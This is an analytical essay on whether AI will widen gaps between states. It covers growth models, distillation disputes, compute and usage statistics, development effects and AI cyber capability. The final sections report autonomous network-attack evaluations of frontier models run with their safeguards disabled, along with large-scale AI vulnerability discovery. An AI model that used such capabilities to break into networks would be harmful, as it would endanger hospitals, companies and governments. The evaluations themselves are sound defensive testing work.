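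At the other extreme, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to American output over a decade. Potlogea and Ho think neither side has good reason to be very confident, which seems right. GATE shows that growth of 30% a year is compatible with fairly standard economics, but it is poor evidence about when or whether such growth will happen. It also models the world as a single economy, so it cannot show whether one country would grow while the others did not.

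### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, examines this question in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which it describes as speculative. When countries grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. Forethought argues that AGI could make growth accelerate, because greater output would pay for more AI workers and robots, which would produce still more. A country that started ahead could then widen its lead. Forethought accepts that most economists do not expect growth to accelerate in this way.

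In its simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If output starts at Y₀, then after t years it is

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. Suppose one country has 60% of world output and grows 12% a year at first, while the rest of the world has 40% and grows 8%. After about eight years the leader's output would shoot towards infinity, while everyone else's would only have tripled. Real growth would hit physical limits first, but by then the leader could be producing almost everything.

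The other countries can trade with each other and so grow as one large economy. To outgrow them, a country would therefore need to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past half, since Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The comparison is weak because Britain started from a tiny share and never produced much more than a tenth of world output, whereas the United States would have to outproduce everyone else combined.

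The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so they could try it as a bloc. But once the bloc had left the rest of the world behind, it could split, and the larger part could leave the smaller behind in the same way, so a cautious ally might not want to set the precedent.

No country can make advanced chips alone. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. It argues that the leading country might accept this because very fast growth would soon make up the loss. Voters might disagree, since the Great Depression cut American output by much less.

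Forethought is least certain about whether a leader could stop others from copying its technology. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An American AI might teach workers in Germany to build better robots, which would leave both the robots and the factories in Germany. The US government could ban such sales, but American companies would then earn less and might lose the market to China.

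Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to block copying. It thinks this effort would most likely come from a coalition of the United States and its allies that extends today's chip controls against authoritarian states. A leader could then make its advantage permanent by claiming the energy and materials of space. Forethought sets aside military responses, which is a large omission, because a nuclear-armed rival that expected to become permanently irrelevant would have a strong reason to sabotage or attack the leader early.

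### How followers catch up

Followers can copy published ideas, download open-weight models, and learn from the answers of models they cannot download. According to Forethought, OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to imitate just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose as the model used more compute to answer. DeepSeek released R1, a similar model, four months later. Companies have become more careful about what they disclose. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's assessment.

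Training a model on a stronger model's answers is called distillation. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* describes a project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, an expensive American model that had to solve each problem only once. They had another OpenAI model translate the answers and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

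In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these Chinese companies' strategy and write that it greatly reduces the time and money needed to train a frontier model. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading, saying it omits the cost of the data the company took from American models.

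China rejects the accusation. Its embassy in Washington called it a "deliberate attack" on the country's AI industry, and a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, credited Chinese progress to self-reliance and scientific strength, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Reuters reported that Chinese officials had been milder in private talks in July, when they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments.

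The reported scale of the copying is more believable than the claim that it explains China's progress. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out seven months after R1 and could have helped only with later versions. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side offered a way to measure how much distillation contributed.

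Distillation is a better way to stay close behind a leader than to overtake one. It cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the student model still needs chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

A leader can prevent distillation by keeping its best models to itself, because outsiders cannot train on the answers of a model they cannot use. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic has three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the latest scores well above its best public model. But an unreleased model earns no money from customers, so a company that wants to reinvest its profits eventually has to release models that imitators can learn from.

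### Do better algorithms help leaders or followers?

Having the most chips may not keep a state ahead, because progress also comes from better algorithms. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that these have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some at the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. That is less than outsiders had typically estimated, though a commenter replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) pointed out that the largest models may have used more.

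Better methods can help states that are behind catch up, because an engineer can carry a method to another country far more easily than anyone could move a data centre. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a state with a tenth of the leader's compute could reach the leader's present level in about two years, provided it learned the methods. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects that AI might find many fundamental improvements as soon as 2027, and notes that simple ideas in the field have often gone unnoticed for years. Any simple improvements that AI found would be especially easy for other states to copy.

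However, finding good algorithms takes many experiments, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Some methods also work best at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A state with few chips would gain little from stealing such a method.

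Secrecy would help leaders too. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish believes that his company trains models more efficiently than its rivals, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. If so, its methods give it an advantage that counting chips would not reveal. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a forum version of Forethought's analysis, argues that leaks would become much rarer once AI did the research, because no human employee would know the important secrets. That may be true of leaks through gossip and defectors, but thieves could still copy the AI itself.

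Sharing an algorithm does not make states equal. If the algorithm doubles what each chip can do, a state with ten times as many chips as its rival still has ten times as much effective compute. But the weaker state can now do things it could not do before, perhaps including dangerous ones. Shared algorithms could thus increase volatility without reducing inequality much. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) reports that Anthropic puts its own lead over the major Chinese developers at six to twelve months. By that estimate, neither secrecy nor a large advantage in compute has yet produced a lead of several years.

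### Ding on adoption

A lead in inventing AI may also matter less than it appears. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that great powers rise by adopting general-purpose technologies (those that nearly every industry can use, such as electricity) across their whole economies. An older theory held that a state rises by being first in a few fast-growing new industries and keeping most of the profits. Ding thinks general-purpose technologies take decades to raise productivity, so early profits matter less than how widely a country eventually uses them.

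Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. In the first, France had outstanding scientists and elite engineering schools, but Britain had more mechanics who could install, adapt and repair machines in ordinary workshops. In the second, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes, while the United States spread machine tools across many industries and trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. The United States became the leading economic power. In the late twentieth century, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans feared it would overtake the United States. But American businesses adopted computers more widely, helped by a larger supply of software engineers, and Japan never caught up.

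The common factor is what Ding calls skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, training and technical standards that give a country many competent engineers as well as a few brilliant ones. By this argument, a country could have the best AI model and still lose ground to one that taught more people to use a slightly worse model. Three cases cannot rule out other causes, such as the United States' large population and abundant land and coal. But the Japanese case suggests that a country's most impressive industry can be a poor guide to its future.

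AI might differ from earlier technologies because it can do some of the work of adoption itself. People had to redesign factories around electric motors and teach workers to use them, whereas an AI model can write the software that connects it to a company's records. In a further example from Forethought, an AI instructs German factory workers. If models become good at this, a country with few engineers could use millions of AI ones, and it would be limited by access to AI rather than by training. Countries with weak technical schools might catch up quickly if they could buy enough AI. If they could not, the states with the most chips would have an advantage in both invention and adoption.

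AI cannot remove every obstacle that slowed earlier technologies. Regulators must still approve the riskiest uses, factories still need new machines and grid connections, and managers may not want to hand over control. Ding's cases therefore probably remain a good guide to industries that depend on physical equipment and public trust, but they are a weaker guide to software and office work, because AI is best at the work of the engineers who used to be scarce.

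China's policy fits Ding's theory well. In January 2026, according to Reuters, eight government agencies published a plan for AI in manufacturing that supports distillation as a way to make models small and cheap enough for industry. If adoption still takes forty years, a seven-month lag in models is about 1.5% of that time, and a country with better factories and training could easily make it up. If AI shortened adoption to three years, the same lag would be almost a fifth of the time.

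## How unequal are states in AI today?

Whether AI adoption takes three years or forty, states are starting from unequal positions. How unequal they look depends on the measure. The United States has most of the world's AI chips, but the share of people who use AI is slightly higher in Hungary.

### Where the computing power is

The broadest recent estimate, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* in October 2026, is that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries, with almost four-fifths of the world's people, share the remaining 18%. The estimate is based on customs records and data on domestic production.

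In May 2025, according to Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of the world's large AI clusters, which are groups of chips that work together on the same job. China had 15%. Germany, Japan and France, which have long had powerful scientific supercomputers, played only marginal roles. Governments and universities built many of the older supercomputers, but technology companies now build most AI clusters, and the largest of those companies are American.

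Both methods can undercount a country's chips. A count of clusters misses any that their owners don't disclose, and staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026), who used Epoch AI's data, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound. Customs records can miss smuggled chips or place them in the wrong country. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

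Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese companies' share of the world's leading AI compute at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. By comparing evidence of chips leaving legal supply chains with evidence of their resale inside China, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Including these chips gives China roughly 8% of world compute, with a range of about 6% to 11%. The top of that range is less than a sixth of the American share.

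China's own chips are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory chips, that share could fall to around 1% by 2028.

A country may not control the AI chips on its territory. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, examines how much AI compute is in each country, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supply the chips. It surveys nine large cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet and together have about 70% of the world market.

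The survey counted 225 cloud regions, each a group of large, connected data centres. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, 132 of the regions had AI chips. They were in 33 countries, of which 24 had chips suited to training models. The other nine could mainly run models that were already trained. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, a 2024 paper by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins that used the same method, called these two groups the "Compute North" and the "Compute South". Most countries had no public cloud AI compute, and the paper called them the "Compute Desert".

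A country where the survey found no AI chips may still have some in a university or a company's private data centre, since the survey covers only public clouds. The survey also counts cloud regions rather than chips, so it can count a country with one modest data centre the same as one with a huge complex.

Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its location. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48% of them, weighted by investment, a rough substitute for computing power, which few owners disclose. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

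Chip supply is the most concentrated of all. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which charts the Oxford survey data, reports that American companies supply more than 95% of AI chips and that only the United States and China have domestic suppliers. These figures go by the nationality of the company that sells the chip, but a Taiwanese factory makes most of the chips that American companies sell, so even the United States is less self-sufficient than the 95% figure suggests.

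The poorest countries rent hardly any computing power from abroad, though in principle renting is an option for countries without data centres. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud computing exports. In 2023 high-income countries bought 84% of US exports of these services, upper-middle-income countries 14% and lower-middle-income countries 2%. The share of low-income countries rounded to zero. These figures cover all cloud computing, not just AI, but a country that rents almost no computing power is unlikely to be renting much for AI.

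### Who uses AI

The two main sets of figures on AI use by country come from Microsoft and Anthropic, which both sell AI and have data mostly on their own customers.

Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) reports shares of 28.8% in the Global North, roughly the richer countries, and 16.2% in the Global South. The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3%. The United States came 21st, just behind Hungary, with 33.0%, according to Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18*.

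*Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's method. Microsoft uses data from Windows computers to calculate the share of reasonably active users who visit AI services, including its competitors'. It multiplies this share by an estimate of how many people in the country have a computer or tablet, then scales the result up to include phones.

Each step can introduce errors. Many users, particularly in parts of Europe, refuse to send Microsoft their data, so it blends the figures for those countries with the world average. It has little data from Russia and Iran, and only partial data from China. Countries with too few users share a regional average, which is why Nigeria, Ghana, Mali and Niger all have exactly 8.71% in the 2025 results. Microsoft also sets a minimum for its estimate of access to computers, because without one the figures for the poorest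 countries would look unrealistically low. The figures are therefore least reliable for the poorest countries, which matter most in measuring inequality.

The South is not catching up with the North in AI use, but it has barely fallen further behind in relative terms. The gap grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.1 in early 2026, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and then to 12.6. Use grew by about a quarter in both groups over that year, and when two groups grow at the same rate from different levels, the gap in percentage points always widens. People in the North were 1.75 times as likely as people in the South to use AI at the start and 1.78 times as likely at the end.

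Much of the gap comes from older inequalities in internet access. About 90% of people in the North use the internet, compared with 66% in the South. Dividing the early 2026 figures for AI use by these shares reduces the North's advantage from 1.8 times to 1.3 times. Misra and colleagues had separate estimates for the 15 countries with the lowest internet access. Only 9% of working-age people there used AI, but among those online the share was 23%, compared with 20% in the other countries. In Zambia, the share was 12% overall and 34% among those online. People who get online early in a poor country tend to be richer and better educated than their neighbours, so the next group to connect may be slower to take up AI.

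Language also affects AI use. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little written material for training models, even after accounting for income and internet access. This barrier can fall quickly when models improve. Use in South Korea rose from 25.9% in mid-2025 to 37.1% in March 2026, and Microsoft links part of the rise to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was much better at Korean than earlier models. Speakers of smaller languages may wait longer for such improvements because they offer companies fewer paying customers.

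The Anthropic Economic Index of September 2025 shows much greater inequality than Microsoft's figures for 2025. The index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of working-age people, so a score of 1 means average use. Israel scored 7, Singapore about 4.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Singapore's score was 17 times India's, while the ratio between the two countries in Microsoft's figures was only about four.

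Microsoft counts users, so a person who asks a chatbot for recipes counts the same as one who programs with AI all day, while Anthropic measures the amount of use. Claude is also especially popular with programmers, and Anthropic does not offer it in China. The inequality in AI use as a whole probably lies between the two companies' figures. If so, counting users understates it, because heavy users are more concentrated in rich countries than users in general.

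Neither company measures what people gain from AI. Világgazdaság's *Van valami, amiben Magyarország maga mögé utasította az egész régiót* (2026) reports Microsoft's warning that wide use does not show that a country's firms have become more productive. Hungary's lead over the United States in AI use therefore does not show that Hungarian firms have gained more from it.

### Money, models and rankings

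Private AI investment is more unequal than AI use. Stanford's 2025 AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, a ratio of almost 12 to 1. These figures are two years old and leave out most government money, which matters more in China. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that China's six leading AI companies had about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

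The gap in models is narrower. The same edition of the Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese institutions and three from European ones. The count depends on judgements about which models are notable, and it gives a minor model the same weight as a frontier one. Chinese models come close to American ones on some tests, but other countries have achieved much less. A chart by Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

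The result is that a country's rank can change completely from one measure to another.

| Country | AI compute since 2022 | Domestic AI chip supplier | People aged 15–64 using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | Yes | 33.0% (mid-2026) |
| China | about 10% | Yes | about 20% (mid-2025) |
| United Arab Emirates | part of the other 18% | No | 73.3% (mid-2026) |
| France | part of the other 18% | No | 49.6% (mid-2026) |

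The United Arab Emirates has the world's highest rate of AI use but relies on foreign chips. China's rate is low, but Misra and colleagues estimated that it had more than 195 million users, the most of any country. This large home market gives Chinese developers customers and experience that a small rich country cannot provide. The ownership columns probably matter more for power between states, because a supplier can refuse to sell, while use matters more for living standards.

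### Projections of a wider gap

The International Monetary Fund tried to estimate how AI will affect incomes in different countries in a working paper, *The Global Impact of AI* (2025). It combines three differences between countries:

1. Exposure is how much of a country's work AI could affect. An earlier IMF study put this at about 60% of jobs in rich countries, 40% in emerging economies and 26% in low-income countries, where more people farm or do other manual work.
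2. Preparedness is how well a country could put AI to use, judging by its digital infrastructure, skills, capacity for innovation and regulation.
3. Access is whether its firms can get the necessary data, chips and software.

An IMF model estimates how much AI raises productivity in each part of the economy, then calculates the effects on trade and investment. The IMF found that AI could boost growth in rich countries by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Better preparedness and access would help poorer countries, but probably not enough to close the gap.

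Exposure, the share of jobs AI affects, may explain much of this. If AI raised productivity in proportion to exposure, rich countries would gain 2.3 times as much as low-income ones (60% divided by 26%), even if both were equally prepared. A government can build power lines and train teachers, but it cannot quickly shift its workforce from farming to office jobs.

AI could boost output twice as much in rich countries as in poor ones and still barely change the ratio between their incomes. If it added 4% to a rich country's output over ten years and 2% to a poor country's, the ratio would grow by about 2%, which is tiny compared with the existing gap, and both countries would be richer. Incomes would diverge much more only if AI had a far greater effect on growth, as in the GATE model, and mainly in rich countries.

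UN agencies have given stronger warnings. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the UN body for trade and development, projected that the AI market would grow from $189 billion in 2023 to $4.8 trillion in 2033. That implies growth of about 38% a year for a decade, so the projection is best read as a guess about scale. The report also found that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, paid for 40% of the world's corporate research and development. This figure is firmer, and it is more relevant because it shows where the profits from new products are likely to go.

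*The Next Great Divergence*, a December 2025 UN Development Programme report on Asia and the Pacific, warns that AI could reverse the past half century of catching up by poorer Asian countries. The title refers to the industrial revolution, when Western Europe and the United States pulled far ahead of everyone else. The report also estimates that AI could add around two percentage points to the region's annual growth. Both could happen, because the region includes Singapore as well as Afghanistan, where Microsoft's regional estimate put AI use at about 5% in 2025. The report does not show that divergence has begun.

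### How poor countries could lose

Slower gains would leave poor countries relatively worse off, but the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that some could become poorer in absolute terms. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), they point out that many developing countries have grown by selling goods and services produced by low-wage workers. If machines become cheaper than those workers, the countries lose their main advantage in trade.

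Suppose an American company pays a call centre in the Philippines $10 for each hour of work, and AI becomes able to do the same work for $2. The company saves $8 an hour. If the Filipino workers find other jobs that produce only $4 an hour, the Philippines loses $6 an hour. The world is richer, because the savings are larger than the loss, but the gains go to the American company, its customers and the AI developer. Nothing in the market makes any of them compensate the Philippines.

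The government in Manila would also lose tax revenue. It could tax the call centre and its workers, whereas an AI company pays most of its taxes where it reports its profits. The Philippines would therefore have less money to retrain people just as more of them needed it. Within a country, a government can tax those who gain from a new technology and help those who lose, but no government can do this between countries, and foreign aid is a small and unreliable substitute.

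Countries that export factory goods may be safer for now than those that export office work. Automating a garment factory takes robots that can handle soft cloth, and software has improved much faster than robots. Korinek and Stiglitz's argument is theoretical and predates ChatGPT. Poor countries would gain from cheaper imports, and clients might buy more call-centre work if AI made it better and cheaper. The loss to the Philippines also depends on what else its call-centre workers could do, and would be zero if they could produce $10 an hour in other jobs.

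### Cheap experts

AI could also help poor countries more than rich ones, because they have so few doctors, teachers and engineers. A chatbot that is slightly worse than a good doctor adds little in Boston, but it could be valuable in a village where the nearest doctor is a day's journey away. Poor countries would not need to train a model or own a data centre to benefit.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), a World Bank study, tested after-school English lessons in Nigeria in which pupils used Microsoft's AI assistant with a teacher's guidance. Pupils chosen at random for the six-week programme scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than the comparison group, a large gain for so short a time. But the comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the benefit may have come from the additional hours rather than from AI.

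OpenAI and the clinic company Penda Health studied almost 40,000 patient visits in Nairobi. Clinicians with an AI system that checked their decisions made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than those without it. The study did not find a statistically significant improvement in how patients later felt. OpenAI also supplied the model, so an independent replication would be more convincing.

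A third trial, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis and colleagues, 2024), gave some Kenyan business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp. The adviser made no difference on average. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by about 15%, while struggling owners did about 8% worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems. AI may thus give the most help to people in poor countries who are already doing well, just as it may give the most help to the strongest countries.

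The trials took place where people already had electricity, an internet connection and somebody to organise the work. Microsoft estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI. For everyone else, AI's effect depends largely on whether their country exports the skills that AI makes cheap or lacks them. The Philippines earns billions of dollars from call centres, so it has much to lose. Malawi exports mainly tobacco and has very few doctors, so cheap expertise could help it a great deal if its people could get online and the models worked in Chichewa.

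## Has AI already given some states a cyber or military edge?

AI can already find flaws in the software that poor countries' governments use, though those countries may wait years for it to help their doctors and teachers. In April 2026 an American company had a model that could find such flaws better than almost any human expert, and few governments outside the United States could test it. This is the clearest case so far of AI giving one state a security advantage over others, and the evidence from battlefields is much weaker.

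### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, a general-purpose model whose skill at hacking came from its skill at programming and reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model could also work out how to exploit many of these flaws, usually without human help.

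Anthropic did not release the model to the public, because it had no safeguards strong enough to stop criminals or hostile states from misusing it. Instead, its Project Glasswing programme gave access to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. The aim was to repair as much software as possible before other developers had similar models.

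Finding flaws was much faster than repairing them. By 22 May the partners had found more than ten thousand serious ones, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Anthropic had also reported 530 to the maintainers of open-source software, many of whom are volunteers, and they had repaired 75 of those. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Many of the reports were only weeks old, and the industry customarily allows 90 days for a repair, so the proportion repaired should have risen later.

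In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier, a well-known security expert, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also complained that Anthropic wanted people to trust its figures without seeing the details. The company certainly benefits from the publicity, though publishing details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. Outsiders have done some checking of the figures. Six security firms, and Anthropic itself in a few cases, examined 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious, and found that about 91% were real and 62% were serious. Using Mythos, Mozilla also found over ten times as many flaws in a version of its Firefox browser as it had found in an earlier version using Anthropic's previous best model. That comparison doesn't include other companies' models, however, and Schneier may have been nearly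 right that Mythos was no better than those.

### Repairing your own systems or attacking someone else's

A state with early access to such a model can repair its own systems, or it can find weaknesses in other states' systems and keep them secret. These aims often conflict because most countries use the same operating systems and browsers. If an American agency tells Microsoft about a flaw in Windows, Microsoft's fix will also protect computers in Beijing, and the agency will no longer be able to use the flaw to spy on them.

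Countries outside Project Glasswing therefore gained something from it, provided they installed the updates before attackers could work backwards from them to find the flaws they fix, as GLM 5.3 did with Firefox's security fixes. But those updates don't fix software that a bank or tax office has written for itself. Checking that software with AI requires access to a capable model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used a frontier model to check its own research platform. The model found five small weaknesses that together would have let an ordinary user reach other people's data. The search used less than £150 worth of computing, and the institute's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the problem.

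Britain had early access to Mythos Preview because Anthropic let AISI test it, but the European Union had no such access. In April, Politico asked officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Only Germany's agency said it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. Germany's chief banking supervisor urged European governments to ask Anthropic or the US government for access, and the head of Germany's central bank said all relevant institutions should have it. In India, the body that runs the national payments system tried to get early access for itself and a few banks, according to Retail Banker International.

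The American government had a say in who got the model. The Next Web's *Europe's finance ministers are about to discuss an AI model* reported that the National Security Agency, which protects American government systems and spies abroad, was using it. The White House opposed a plan to admit about 70 more organisations because it worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve them all without affecting the government's own use. In May, Semafor reported that three Japanese banks had obtained access after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. At the end of that month, European Commission officials were still preparing to travel to San Francisco to ask for access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

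Access widened after Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the project, including operators of power, water and health services. The countries included France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. On 12 June the US government suspended foreign access to two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 by September, but Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* noted that it did not have the latest version, 5.1.

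These delays matter more than they would for most products. European banks that joined in June got access about two months after their American competitors. If the NSA was using the model to look for weaknesses in foreign systems, few foreign defenders had an equally good tool for finding them during those two months. No public evidence shows whether it was. The countries that joined in June were all on good terms with Washington, so a state's relations with the United States affected its access to the best means of defence.

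### What the British tests measured

AISI has published the most useful series of tests, in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself on a simulated network, called a cyber range. The first range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. Attacking it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average.

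AISI gave Mythos Preview access to the network at the start of the test. The network had planted weaknesses and no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but that the test could not show whether it would succeed against a good defence.

| Results reported in 2026 | Cyber range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
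|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| July | The Last Ones | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

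Zero Energy is much harder. AISI spent five months building it and did not expect any model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. It imitates the network of a company with commercial secrets, and models had to take control of the part used for research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the network's defences, and AISI planted no weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra still succeeded every time. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The earlier GPT-6 Astra had a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The even older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

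AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no human or AI security team was watching the network. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the network had none of the online services that most organisations use to manage their users. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no passwords. The test therefore shows what a model can do after someone has got it partly inside the network. AISI plans to start the models outside the network in a later version of the test.

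### What the tests say about attacks by states

These tests are more relevant to states because the safeguards were switched off. A government might persuade or order a company in its own country to switch them off, and anyone can remove most safeguards from an open-weight model. But a state that breaks into a foreign ministry or a power grid usually wants to stay hidden for months, and the tests did not measure whether a model could evade a competent security team. They also provide little evidence about the best-protected targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges and none of the elite ones when tested on real software and hardware.

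The tests may also understate the danger because AISI did not measure how much the models could help a skilled human attacker. Intelligence agencies employ many such people and could break into well-defended networks long before AI, so the main change for them may be scale. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, a hundred runs would cost less than $17,000. An agency could therefore attack many more networks at once and keep its experts for the ones where the model failed. A state with few experts could attempt operations that were previously beyond it.

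Peter Haigh, a senior NCSC official, considered it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He stressed that the Zero Energy result did not prove that AI could reliably defeat any well-protected organisation. Both statements fit the evidence. The immediate danger is to ordinary companies, hospitals and local governments with old software and small security teams. A hostile state could do a lot of harm through them without entering a military network.

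### How long a cyber lead lasts

Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Anthropic's Mythos Preview on AISI's short expert tasks, The Decoder reported. Both models are American, so the United States' lead outlasted Anthropic's.

In July, Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 shortly before its planned open-weight release (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, about three months after an American model first did so. Three months therefore underestimates the gap, because Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and did much worse at turning known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into complete attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best earlier open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed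 frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

A six-month gap can still be large when models improve this quickly. AISI measures the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need for them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model six months ahead could handle tasks about 2.4 times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend, but it is unclear by how much, because only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

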